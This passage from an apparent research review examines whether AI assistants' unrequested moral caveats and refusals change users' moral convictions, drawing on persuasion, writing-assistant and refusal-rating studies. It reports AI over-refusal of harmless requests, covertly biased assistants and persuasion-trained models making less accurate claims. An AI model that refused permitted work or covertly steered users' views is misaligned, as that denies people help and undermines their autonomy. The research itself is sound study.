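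Even the corrected effects could be partly due to regression to the mean. The chatbot always steered people towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to drift that way on their own. Someone who presses 8 on a day when they would usually press 7 will probably press something nearer 7 next time, and that change would look like persuasion in the results. The average for the control scenes doesn't show this drift, because high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose cancelled each other out.

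To deal with this, the researchers compared the steered scenes with control scenes that had started on the same side of the midpoint. Right after the chat, the steered ratings had changed significantly more, so ordinary drift can't explain the immediate effect. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker, because by the follow-up, ratings of control scenes that started high had also fallen significantly. The researchers compared how the two sets changed between the second and third ratings, but they don't report a comparison of the total change from first rating to last, which would be more informative.

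Discussion alone might also make people more moderate, and nobody in the control condition discussed the scene they had just rated. After five minutes of considering why a manager might promote a relative, a person could soften a harsh judgment, or find something wrong with a scene that hadn't bothered them before. Either change would look as if the chatbot had steered them. A chatbot that discussed the scenes without arguing for a harsher or more lenient judgment would have separated the two explanations, as would one that tried to make lenient people more lenient.

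Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. They infer this because people found the steering chatbot about as likable and convincing as the other one, which isn't the same as asking them whether they had noticed the influence. The researchers suggest that AI influence outlasts human influence, but the experiment can't show this because no human tried to persuade the participants.

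There is still decent evidence, from a small group of young adults, that a chatbot can shift moral judgments of fairly ordinary behaviour without lecturing. But the conversations lasted five minutes and were only about that behaviour, which is far more exposure than a one-sentence ethical comment under a recipe.

### Advice works without good reasons

A single short piece of advice can also change people's answers, and the reasons it gives seem to matter surprisingly little. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used dilemmas that people might bring to an assistant. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. British participants rated what the person should do on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to +50 (the generous one).

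In the first of three experiments, 189 people read four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o about each dilemma. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read generous advice. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to a philosopher with a doctorate made no significant difference.

In the next experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma before and after using a chatbot called AdviceAI. For half of them, AdviceAI had first given useless answers to other questions. It told one participant with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated this version as far less trustworthy, but its advice changed their answers to the dilemma just as much.

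Selfish advice moved people's answers by about 18 points in that experiment, while generous advice moved them by only 6 to 11, according to figures derived from the researchers' statistical model. Part of the gap may arise because most people already lean towards generosity and so have less room to move that way. Still, a chatbot that gave people permission to break a promise changed more answers than one that reminded them to keep it. An assistant that reassures people could therefore affect their verdicts more than one that moralizes. This fits the sycophancy experiments in which flattery left people surer that they had been right in a quarrel.

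The last experiment, with 663 people, tested the effect of the reasons. Everyone received selfish advice from a chatbot that had behaved sensibly up to then. One group read the same reasoned advice as before. A second read a bare recommendation, padded to the same length by restating the dilemma. A third read a recommendation with absurd reasons, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200.

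Answers became about 10 points more selfish when the advice came with good reasons and 7 points more selfish when it came with none, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. When the reasons were absurd, answers became 7 points more generous. Landes and colleagues conclude that people mostly check that moral advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it, rather than weighing the reasons given.

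The gap between absurd reasons and no reasons is well supported, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. The evidence that absurd advice backfired is weaker. The researchers hadn't predicted the reversal, and no group answered twice without advice, so some of the 7 points might have appeared anyway. The experiment also had too few people to rule out a small advantage for good reasons.

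The same pattern appears in a very different dilemma. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed one of these answers to Americans who faced the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a stranger in front of it.

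Among participants who read ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice, 63 percent said it was right to push the stranger, compared with 25 percent of those who read its argument against. In the whole experiment, 80 percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments participants believed they would have made without it also varied with the advice they had happened to read, so they evidently underestimated its influence.

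The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the advice and who had given it. They had planned this exclusion in advance, and it makes sense for studying how advice affects people who have taken it in. But users who skip an ethical comment at the end of a recipe are more like the people who were excluded.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a preregistered follow-up with 1,269 people in which some of the answers gave only a recommendation, without arguments. The table shows the percentage who said it was right to push the stranger.

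| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77 | 23 |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75 | 18 |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78 | 19 |

People found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they didn't follow it more often. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant and welcome any advice as an easy way out. If so, the result shouldn't carry over well to unrequested remarks. Someone who asks for a foie gras recipe has no dilemma until the assistant mentions how the ducks are treated, and may not welcome the remark.

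The trolley experiments also used advice that ChatGPT gave in December 2022. By the time of the follow-up paper, ChatGPT no longer took sides on the trolley problem. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports another change between versions, in which ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more favourable to sacrificing one person for several. When hundreds of millions of people use the same chatbot, such a change reaches all of them at about the same time.

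### How large and lasting the effects are in politics

Experiments on political persuasion are far bigger than those on moral advice, so they give better estimates of how large the effects are and how long they last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models were instructed to persuade people of a particular position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100.

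People who talked with GPT-4.5 agreed about 10.5 points more than people who had no such conversation. A 200-word message from the same model raised agreement by 6.9 points, roughly two thirds as much. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained.

Experiments before elections found effects that were similarly durable but smaller, at least in the United States. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports a US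 shift of nearly four points out of 100, about a third of which remained weeks later. The initial shift was larger than the usual effect of a video advertisement. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, and it isn't clear whether the same would happen in a real campaign.

These two sets of experiments make the result from Hong Kong look unusual. They had tens of thousands of participants, and more than half of the effect disappeared within a month. Changes in moral judgments might conceivably last longer than changes in policy opinions, but the Hong Kong study's 47 participants are poor evidence for that.

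The models persuaded people mainly by making factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models different strategies. Telling a model to supply as much information as possible produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of moral values the listener already holds, did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Training for persuasion helped more, especially when a second model picked the most promising of a dozen or more possible replies. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

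A developer who wanted an assistant to win arguments would therefore have little reason to make it preach. But moral reframing could persuade fewer people and still moralize the issue more, because moral conviction can change independently of persuasion, as it did in the technology experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues.

Across the strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale. If that figure applied directly, the single fact in a caveat about force-feeding would shift agreement by 0.3 points, and perhaps a third of that shift would last a month. This is only a rough guide, because the models that made more claims also differed in other ways, and the participants were not cooking when they read the claims.

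It isn't settled whether a chatbot needs to converse with people to persuade them. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor individually tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their two studies covered controversial issues in the United States, and opinions on such issues may be harder to change. The question matters a good deal for AI assistants because most of their caveats are closer to a generic message, and users seldom reply to them.

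These experiments also do not show what happens when an assistant returns to the same theme for months. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, proposes that researchers repeat advice across many dilemmas to see whether people eventually internalize the adviser's moral outlook.

### Influence on people who are busy with something else

All these chatbots were designed to persuade people or give them a recommendation, and the participants were paying attention to the issue. An ethical caveat is usually a by-product of the developer's effort to make the assistant careful. If it changes the moral views of a user who asked for help with dinner, neither the developer nor the user intended that. Experiments with writing assistants are closer to this situation, because the participants are busy writing and encounter the AI's opinions in its help with their text.

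In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to favour one side. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it.

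Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue in its favour as people who wrote alone. Laziness doesn't fully explain the difference. On average, people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. Even those who spent four to six minutes on the post wrote noticeably more in line with the assistant's view.

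Their opinions also seemed to change. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written without an assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

Jakesch and colleagues covered only one topic and did not measure participants' opinions before the task, because people who have just stated an opinion tend to stick to it. Later experiments by some of the same researchers addressed both limitations. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) studied 2,582 people writing about several issues and again found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. In one of the two experiments,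 with 1,097 people, they had recorded participants' views weeks earlier, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

The suggestions influenced people more than similar arguments in ordinary text did, and warning people about the bias, before or after the task, did not help. According to Scientific American, views shifted even among people who used none of the suggested words. This last result is the most relevant to caveats because it means people can reject an AI's suggestions and still be influenced by considering them.

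*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, suggests how this could happen. Writers who would otherwise search their own memory for something to say shift to judging and developing the assistant's suggestions. Suppose someone is writing a dinner party invitation, and the assistant suggests adding that the menu is cruelty-free. The host deletes the phrase because the menu includes foie gras, but has now thought about cruelty in connection with the dinner. Such suggestions could lead to moral recognition, although these experiments didn't test this.

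These assistants differ from one that adds caveats in two ways. The researchers made them argue strongly for one side, sentence after sentence, on the subject the person was writing about. People were also writing an opinion in their own name, which someone reading a recipe doesn't have to do, and writing it may have persuaded them more than anything the assistant proposed.

Writing assistants could also spread moral language to people who never use them. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, reviews earlier experiments on writing suggestions. People wrote more positive reviews when the suggestions leaned positive, and essays became more alike. In one experiment, Indian authors who wrote with an AI described their own festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. If assistants often suggested phrases such as "the more responsible choice", people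 would presumably use them in emails and reviews that others read.

Readers might then misjudge what the writer thinks. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help changes the way readers see a writer and the writer's opinions. For example, a restaurant owner might take foie gras off the menu only because of its price, then have an assistant polish the notice. If the notice mentions compassion, customers will think that one more respectable person objects to foie gras on principle. Enough such notices could change what people believe their neighbours think, even if the neighbours' own views stay the same.

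This is a guess about moral wording in particular, and the experiments on wording were on writing, not speech. A word can also spread without the conviction behind it, since people can pick up "sustainable" from an assistant as easily as "delve" and mean little by it.

### A stricter verdict is not moralization

In these experiments, people rated how immoral an act was, said what someone should do, or gave their views on policies, candidates and social media. Researchers can't tell from these answers whether participants had come to see the subject as a moral one. They would also need to ask the moral-conviction questions.

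How immoral people rate an act and how strongly they hold a moral conviction about it can differ widely. Suppose Anna and Ben both talk to a chatbot like the one in Hong Kong about a scene in which a man loudly tells his wife that her dinner tastes awful. In the invented ratings below, immorality runs from 1 to 9 and moral conviction from 1 to 5.

| Person | Immorality before | Immorality after | Moral conviction before | Moral conviction after |
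| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Anna has always thought that respect between husband and wife is a basic moral question. She first gives the man a 4 because she pictures a clumsy joke. When the chatbot asks how the wife might feel if guests were at the table, Anna pictures the scene differently and raises her rating to 7. Her verdict is much stricter, but she hasn't moralized anything, because both ratings rest on the same moral belief.

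Ben gave the man a 4 for bad manners, as he might for eating with his elbows out. During the conversation, it occurs to him that the scene is about how people should treat those who look after them. He then decides that the man was exhausted and is probably sorry, and lowers his rating to 3. Ben has gone through moral recognition and become more lenient. An experiment that recorded only immorality ratings would count Anna as moralized by the chatbot and Ben as more relaxed.

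The same problem affects the other measures to different degrees. Landes and colleagues used a slider to ask what should be done, which people can answer on practical grounds. Their selfish advice about the laptop was largely practical, mentioning market value and what an extra $100 could buy, while the generous advice was about trust and integrity. The technology experiments suggest that the selfish advice might make the sale feel less like a moral matter and the generous advice might make it feel more like one, but the slider would record only whether people's answers had moved left or right. The trolley problem leaves little to moralize because almost everyone already regards pushing a stranger to his death as a moral question.

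The actual ratings from Hong Kong don't settle the question either. The chatbot that softened people's judgments still spent five minutes discussing motives, responsibility and harm, so people's moral conviction could have risen, fallen or stayed the same even though their immorality ratings fell.

A bare recommendation changed verdicts as much as a reasoned one, so an assistant might talk someone out of foie gras merely by calling the mushroom parfait a better choice. But a person who takes that advice without thinking about it has changed a verdict without gaining a moral conviction to apply to veal, or to hold against a neighbour who serves it. On Rozin's account of moral piggybacking, forming such a conviction would take the fact about force-feeding and a principle to connect it with. So reasons could be what makes a caveat moralize, even though they seem to add little to its persuasiveness.

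## How people react when a machine moralizes or refuses

The reasons in an AI's caveat can lead a user to see something as a moral issue only if the user is willing to accept them from a machine, which may depend on whether the user wanted a moral opinion. Most research on AI and moral advice concerns people who asked for it, but the worry about moralization concerns people who didn't.

### Moral appeals from an unlikely source

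In *Is AI suitable to speak about morality?*, marketing researchers Trzebiński, Konuk and Marciniak (2025) studied how consumers respond when an AI makes a moral appeal for fair trade products. They drew on incongruity theory, which in this setting suggests that an appeal works less well if it seems out of character for its source. They also considered people's belief in AI's superiority, which could affect how willing they are to accept such an appeal from a machine.

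If people who are sceptical of AI discount its moral appeals more than others do, this might change the average response less than it changes who responds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 percent of users are sceptics and that a moral remark has half its usual effect on them. The average effect would fall by a fifth (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8), and the people who trust AI would account for three quarters of what remained. The remark would affect those people as much as before, so scepticism among some users wouldn't protect the rest.

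*Economic vs. Moral* (2025) compares human and algorithmic advisers in two studies of short trades, in which an investor profits if a share price falls. Some people find such trades morally objectionable. Human advisers persuaded consumers with moral arguments, while algorithms persuaded them with economic ones.

If people treat recipes the same way, an assistant's remark about the price of foie gras would influence them more than its remark about the ducks. But the moral arguments about short trades gave the listener a justification for a controversial choice. A caveat about ducks discourages the listener from making one, and people may be even less willing to hear that from an algorithm.

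Wording also affects how people react. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes an experiment by Thomas Talhelm and his co-authors on appeals for donations. In each appeal, a person or an AI told the story of a lost home in either the first or the third person. How well an AI's appeal worked depended on whether the voice suited an AI, which has no home to lose. An assistant that mentions the suffering of birds doesn't claim to have suffered itself, so people might discount its remark less.

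These results seem to conflict with the experiments on moral dilemmas, in which people followed an AI's advice about as readily as a person's. Perhaps people who need an answer don't much care where it comes from, while shoppers and donors are wary of someone who wants their money. No known experiment has compared how people react to the same moral remark when they asked for it and when they didn't, so this is only a guess.

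### Being corrected by a chatbot

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested how people react when a chatbot tries to talk them out of an everyday choice. They asked 158 Americans to play someone who had resolved, for instance, to eat less fat or fly less but now intended to order fast food or take a plane. One chatbot was blunt, with messages such as "You should not use a hosepipe." Another politely suggested an alternative. A third seemed to let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself.

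The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Reaction to the message | Blunt | Polite | Slip and correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It made me angry | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| It threatened my freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| It was persuasive | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot provoked the least reactance and was the most persuasive. Some participants found it boring, but on average participants said that all the chatbots made them stop and think to a similar degree. Even the blunt chatbot didn't make the average participant angry, since the average anger ratings for every chatbot were well below the midpoint of 4.

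Half of the choices, such as what to eat or when to sleep, mainly affected the person making them. The rest, such as whether to fly or save water, affected society. Politeness improved persuasiveness by 0.56 points for the personal choices and by 1.08 points for the societal ones. With only about 50 people per chatbot, that difference could be chance. But people could plausibly resent blunt orders about their duties to others more than blunt orders about their own health.

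The experiment probably understates how much people would resist an ethical caveat under a recipe, because the chatbot was reminding participants of a resolution their character had already made, and the character was asking it for help with the decision. The experiment also had no condition in which the chatbot gave no opinion, so we can't tell whether a polite remark provokes more reactance than silence.

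Cox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people found a direct request less threatening, and complied more often, if it ended with a reminder that they were free to refuse. An assistant that mentions the ducks and adds "but it's your dinner" might therefore change more minds than one that lectures. Training assistants not to preach could lead them to make fewer moral remarks, but give each remark more effect.

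Gentle wording also helps when people have asked for a moral judgment. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on replies to people who had asked for a judgment of their own behaviour. Participants compared the original criticism, written by a human or an AI model, with a version that was more receptive to the criticized person's view but still said they were in the wrong. Participants valued the receptive versions, which were almost the same length as the originals. But they were reading criticism of somebody else, which is easier to appreciate than criticism of oneself.

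### How users rate caveats and refusals

The largest study of reactions to unrequested ethical remarks uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a request, see replies from two AI models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a program to label the rest. In an ethical refusal, the model declined the request because of moral, legal or safety concerns. In an ethical disclaimer, it raised such concerns but still helped, as when it said it didn't encourage gambling and then gave a betting formula. Technical refusals and disclaimers cited the model's limits, such as having no access to current prices.

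All the figures below are percentages. The last column covers only comparisons with an ordinary reply, which had no refusal or disclaimer.

| Kind of reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 87.2 | 36 | 33 | 31 | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2 | 38 | 34 | 28 | 27 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7 | 30 | 39 | 31 | 25 |
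| Ethical refusal | 2.7 | 8 | 51 | 41 | 4 |
| Technical refusal | 3.2 | 16 | 46 | 39 | 13 |

People disliked refusals, especially ethical ones. After adjusting for the competing reply, the models involved and the length of the replies, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, a technical refusal by 21 and an ethical disclaimer by 7. Without these adjustments, ethical disclaimers appeared slightly more popular than ordinary replies, because a request that led one model to add a disclaimer often led the other to refuse, and disclaimers easily beat refusals.

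Users therefore tolerate a moral caveat fairly well as long as they get what they asked for, so their irritation can't be relied on to solve the problem. If people disliked caveats as much as refusals, developers who train on users' preferences would have a strong reason to remove the caveats, but other considerations can outweigh a penalty of 7 points.

Refusals were also more unpopular when the request was harmless. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects content such as hate speech and violence, did not flag 70 percent of the requests that were refused on ethical grounds. Some of these involved light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged requests won 7 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for flagged ones. Longer refusals did better, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives.

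Pasch's figures also give a rough idea of how often people saw ethical commentary from older models. Ethical disclaimers and refusals together made up 3.9 percent of replies. A user sending 26 messages a week, the average for ChatGPT users in 2025, would see one or the other about once a week. They would see a disclaimer about once every three weeks, and it would take around 12 years to see 200.

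Both estimates are probably higher than the true figures for everyday use today. People often test models on Chatbot Arena with provocative requests, and over-refusal has since become rarer. Pasch's ethical categories also include legal and safety warnings that count as practical caveats. The count of disclaimers is uncertain too, because only about 100 of the hand-labelled replies were ethical disclaimers, which gave the program few examples to learn from.

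Pasch couldn't tell why people preferred one reply to another, but experiments that vary only the form of a refusal give some idea. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) studied how people perceive different ways of declining a request, when chatbots often used that stock phrase. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites that study as evidence that refusals without a reason are especially frustrating, and borrows three types of refusal from it for a larger experiment.

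In that experiment, 480 Americans each rated eight replies. They read a neutral request, such as one for classic jokes, and imagined having either a harmless motive, such as compiling a coffee-table book, or a harmful one, such as finding jokes to offend people. The reply could be a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal that offered related information, partial help or full help. Partial help meant a cooperative but deliberately vague answer, with no indication that anything had been left out.

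People liked full help best, whatever their imagined motive, and flat refusals least. Partial help lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with an explanation fell between the two. They did slightly better than refusals that offered related information, mainly because they seemed more transparent.

Explaining a refusal therefore makes it more acceptable, but can also moralize the subject. A diner who gets a vague answer about pâté may never learn that anyone objects to foie gras, but a full explanation would mention the force-feeding. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) found that chatbots' refusals often begin with an apology but then raise the stakes, using the language of proper and improper conduct. A user might then think a request was more serious than it had seemed.

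Neither Pasch nor Zheng, Hu and colleagues measured this. Pasch recorded which reply people preferred. Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked people whether the reply was helpful, frustrating or ethically appropriate, and what the model should have done. They found that the form of the reply influenced what people considered appropriate, even when the imagined motive was the same. But these are judgments about how an assistant should behave, and someone can think a model was wrong to refuse a joke without changing their mind about the joke.

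Satisfaction is a poor substitute for such a measure because advice can influence people who think poorly of its source, as it did in the experiments with everyday dilemmas. A diner could likewise rate the foie gras reply badly and still remember what it said about the ducks.

### When people want a machine's moral opinion

People often rate AI's moral advice highly. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared a model's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times's ethics column. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* reports that people rated AI models' answers as more trustworthy, reliable and nuanced than his. In another study, described in The Psychologist, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 286 people ten pairs of passages about social transgressions, with one passage in each pair written by a person and the other by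 an AI. Participants didn't know which was which, and tended to rate the AI's as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy.

Aharoni's result shows that people like how AI models write about morality, but not that they accept a machine as an authority. Readers of an advice column have also chosen to read about ethics, so high ratings for a thoughtful answer to a hard question don't show that a diner would welcome a moral comment about ducks.

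Christian Terwiesch, a Wharton professor who has also studied AI's ethical advice, asked Appiah about the result. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah attributed it to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". If he is right, people may be agreeing with views already familiar to them. An assistant that offers the cultural average would rarely raise a moral concern that was new to someone in the mainstream of that culture, but it might for someone in a minority or another country.

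In 2025, Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in two studies for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*. People who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in the two studies. The correlations remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often mainly because they seek moral advice more often in general. Zheng, Law and colleagues asked how often people consulted 13 other sources that were neither religious nor AI. In the first study, this general habit accounted statistically for about 70 percent of the link between religious practice and asking chatbots, and the belief that chatbots are trusted moral authorities accounted for about another 20 percent. In the second study, the figures were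 about 45 and 23 percent. The researchers measured everything at the same time, so they can't show what causes what. Someone who often consults a chatbot about morality may come to see it as an authority.

This pattern makes moral recognition less likely among the people who consult AI most. People who regularly seek moral advice presumably see much of life in moral terms already, so a chatbot would more often strengthen an existing concern than create a new one. In the second study, the link with religion was stronger among people with better access to other sources of moral advice, which is some evidence that religious people don't turn to chatbots mainly because they have nobody else to ask.

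*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI, describes users who repeatedly asked an assistant to approve their spending, dating, gaming and social media habits. Some of these conversations lasted more than 200 exchanges. The assistant told users what they should and must do, and they often adopted its moral language and rules.

These conversations are the clearest sign so far that an assistant can help someone moralize ordinary habits. But the users kept asking whether they were doing the right thing, so many probably saw a moral question before the assistant answered. These conversations also need a different remedy from unwanted caveats, because a rule against moralizing "when no one asked" would not cover users who did ask.

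Even people who want advice don't accept it in every tone. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao of how people judge chatbots that make moral recommendations. People's trust depended on how well the chatbot's style fitted the seriousness of the situation and the moral choice it made, and neither a friendly nor a logical style was enough to win that trust. If this also holds for unrequested remarks, a solemn warning under a dinner recipe would earn little trust, because most people don't see dinner as a serious matter.

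### Do people resent a machine less than a vegetarian?

People often resent others whose good behaviour feels like a reproach, a reaction psychologists call do-gooder derogation. In the paper that introduced the term, Minson and Monin (2012) asked meat-eaters what words they associated with vegetarians, and nearly half wrote something negative. The more people expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative their words were. In a second study, participants rated vegetarians more harshly if they had first thought about how vegetarians would judge them. The vegetarians in these studies hadn't said anything, so the meat-eaters were reacting to a reproach they had imagined.

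An assistant has no conduct of its own to compare with the user's. It hasn't given up foie gras, so a diner has less reason to feel inferior to it than to a vegetarian. Dismissing a vegetarian as smug or joyless also restores the diner's self-respect, while dismissing software may not. On this reasoning, the diner should resent a remark about the ducks less if it comes from an assistant than if it comes from a vegetarian sister.

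But a machine may also seem to have no right to criticize. The sister gives up something she might enjoy, and people may respect her for that even if she annoys them, whereas an assistant gives up nothing when it disapproves of foie gras. An ethical refusal can imply that the assistant has judged the user's intentions, which Pasch offers as one reason people dislike such refusals. A user may also blame the company behind the assistant, which, unlike the assistant, has conduct of its own that the user can judge.

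Evidence is mixed on whether making a machine more humanlike increases reactance. Cox and colleagues cite a study of dietary advice in which commands in plain text provoked more reactance than the same kind of language from a robot with nonverbal cues. In another study they cite, on sustainability advice, a more humanlike adviser provoked more reactance, especially if it used controlling language. Neither study compared a machine with a person who followed their own advice.

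But a machine can make people feel bad about their own conduct. In *When Machines Stir Our Conscience*, Mücksch, Brendel and Siems (2026) studied how chatbots trigger negative moral emotions. As part of this research, they asked people to put together an imaginary burger menu with a chatbot's help. They looked for a remedy for these emotions in the Macbeth effect, the idea that people want to wash after feeling morally tainted.

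Feelings such as guilt could matter more than resentment. In the courses about meat, people who felt guilt and disgust were more likely to see eating it as a moral issue. An assistant's remarks are milder than a vegetarian's, and they might also meet less resistance if they can cause guilt without giving people a do-gooder to dismiss.

### Where resistance can lead

A diner who resents the assistant's remark about the ducks could keep the same view of foie gras, come to see the dish as less of a moral matter, or start treating its defence as a moral cause.

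| Outcome | How wrong the diner thinks foie gras is | Moral conviction about foie gras | What the diner might say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | Same | Same | "I only wanted the oven temperature." |
| Less of a moral matter | Lower | Lower | "It's just food." |
| A moral cause | Lower | Higher | "People have a right to their traditions." |

The first outcome is probably the most common, because people can easily be annoyed with an assistant without reconsidering the subject. They can skip the remark, tell the assistant to stop, or switch to another assistant. Zheng, Hu and colleagues found that refusals made people less willing to use a model again. If the people who dislike moral remarks leave, the remaining users will be more receptive to such remarks than people in general. A company that surveys only its current users will then underestimate how much its assistant annoys people.

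De-moralization seems most likely for someone who feels slightly uneasy about foie gras and would rather not. A clumsy remark from an assistant gives them an excuse to dismiss both the objection and the assistant. The people whose scores fell slightly after the videos about meat may be an example, although the scale mixed moral conviction with judgments of wrongness. An assistant that lectured often enough could in this way lead many of its users to see a subject as less of a moral issue.

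The third outcome requires the diner to find an opposing principle, such as freedom, tradition or loyalty to the farmers who make foie gras. This seems most likely when people have an opponent to be angry at, like the hostile activists in the Dutch research on Zwarte Piet. A recipe assistant could become such an opponent for users who believe its developers belong to a political camp and are using it to change how they live.

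## What stronger moral conviction does to tolerance and polarization

People who come to condemn foie gras and people who come to defend it on principle have both gained a moral conviction, and either group may then get on worse with those who disagree. Psychologists have good evidence that moral conviction is correlated with intolerance, less evidence that it causes intolerance, and very little evidence from matters as ordinary as food.

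### Keeping a distance

In a 2005 experiment, Skitka, Bauman and Sargis measured intolerance by how far students placed their chairs from another student's. Bauman and Helzer describe it in *Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others* (2023). The experimenter told participants that the student they were about to meet strongly supported abortion rights. Each participant entered a room where a jacket and a book bag marked that student's chair. The experimenter asked the participant to take a chair from a stack, left to look for the missing student, and then returned to measure the distance between the two chairs.

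Stronger moral conviction about abortion predicted sitting further away among participants who opposed abortion and closer among those who supported abortion rights. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for other measures of attitude strength, recorded in class at the start of the semester.

Cole Wright, Cullum and Schwab (2008), in *The Cognitive and Affective Dimensions of Moral Conviction*, found similar effects with a student who opposed abortion and with other issues that people commonly moralize. Participants were also less tolerant of people who disagreed with their moral attitudes, and shared less with them.

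Skitka, Bauman and Sargis also ran surveys on issues such as capital punishment, nuclear power and marijuana. People with stronger moral conviction were less comfortable having those who disagreed with them as friends or romantic partners, and even as shopkeepers or doctors. In another study by the same researchers, summarized in *Green and Good?* (2024), groups discussed a moral issue, and members felt less goodwill towards one another when the group was divided. Skitka and colleagues report that later surveys in China found a similar preference for distance from people who disagreed.

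These results, including those from the laboratory, are correlational because the researchers measured people's moral conviction and didn't assign it. People who moralize abortion may differ from others in ways that the adjustments missed. For example, if all their friends share their view, a stranger who rejects it may seem odder to them.

Wanting to keep one's distance from opponents is also an imprecise sign of intolerance. In its older sense, tolerance means putting up with something one objects to, so a diner who doesn't care what happens to ducks has nothing to tolerate. Someone who would rather not sit next to an opponent but would defend the opponent's right to speak is tolerant in this sense.

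### Moralizing politics in general

A person who uses an assistant every day could see moral caveats on many topics, not just one. Garrett and Bankert (2018), in *The Moral Roots of Partisan Division*, came closer to that situation by studying whether people who moralize politics in general feel more hostile to the other party. They used two national samples of Americans, 1,253 people in 2012 and 1,011 in 2016. In the 2016 survey, people answered two moral-conviction questions about each of eleven issues, from abortion to the budget deficit, and the researchers averaged the answers.

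The table shows how strongly this average and strength of party loyalty each predicted five reactions to the other party, measured from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Each figure is the predicted difference in a reaction between people at the bottom and top of the moralizing or loyalty scale, after adjusting for the other scale and for ideology, religion, political knowledge, education and other characteristics.

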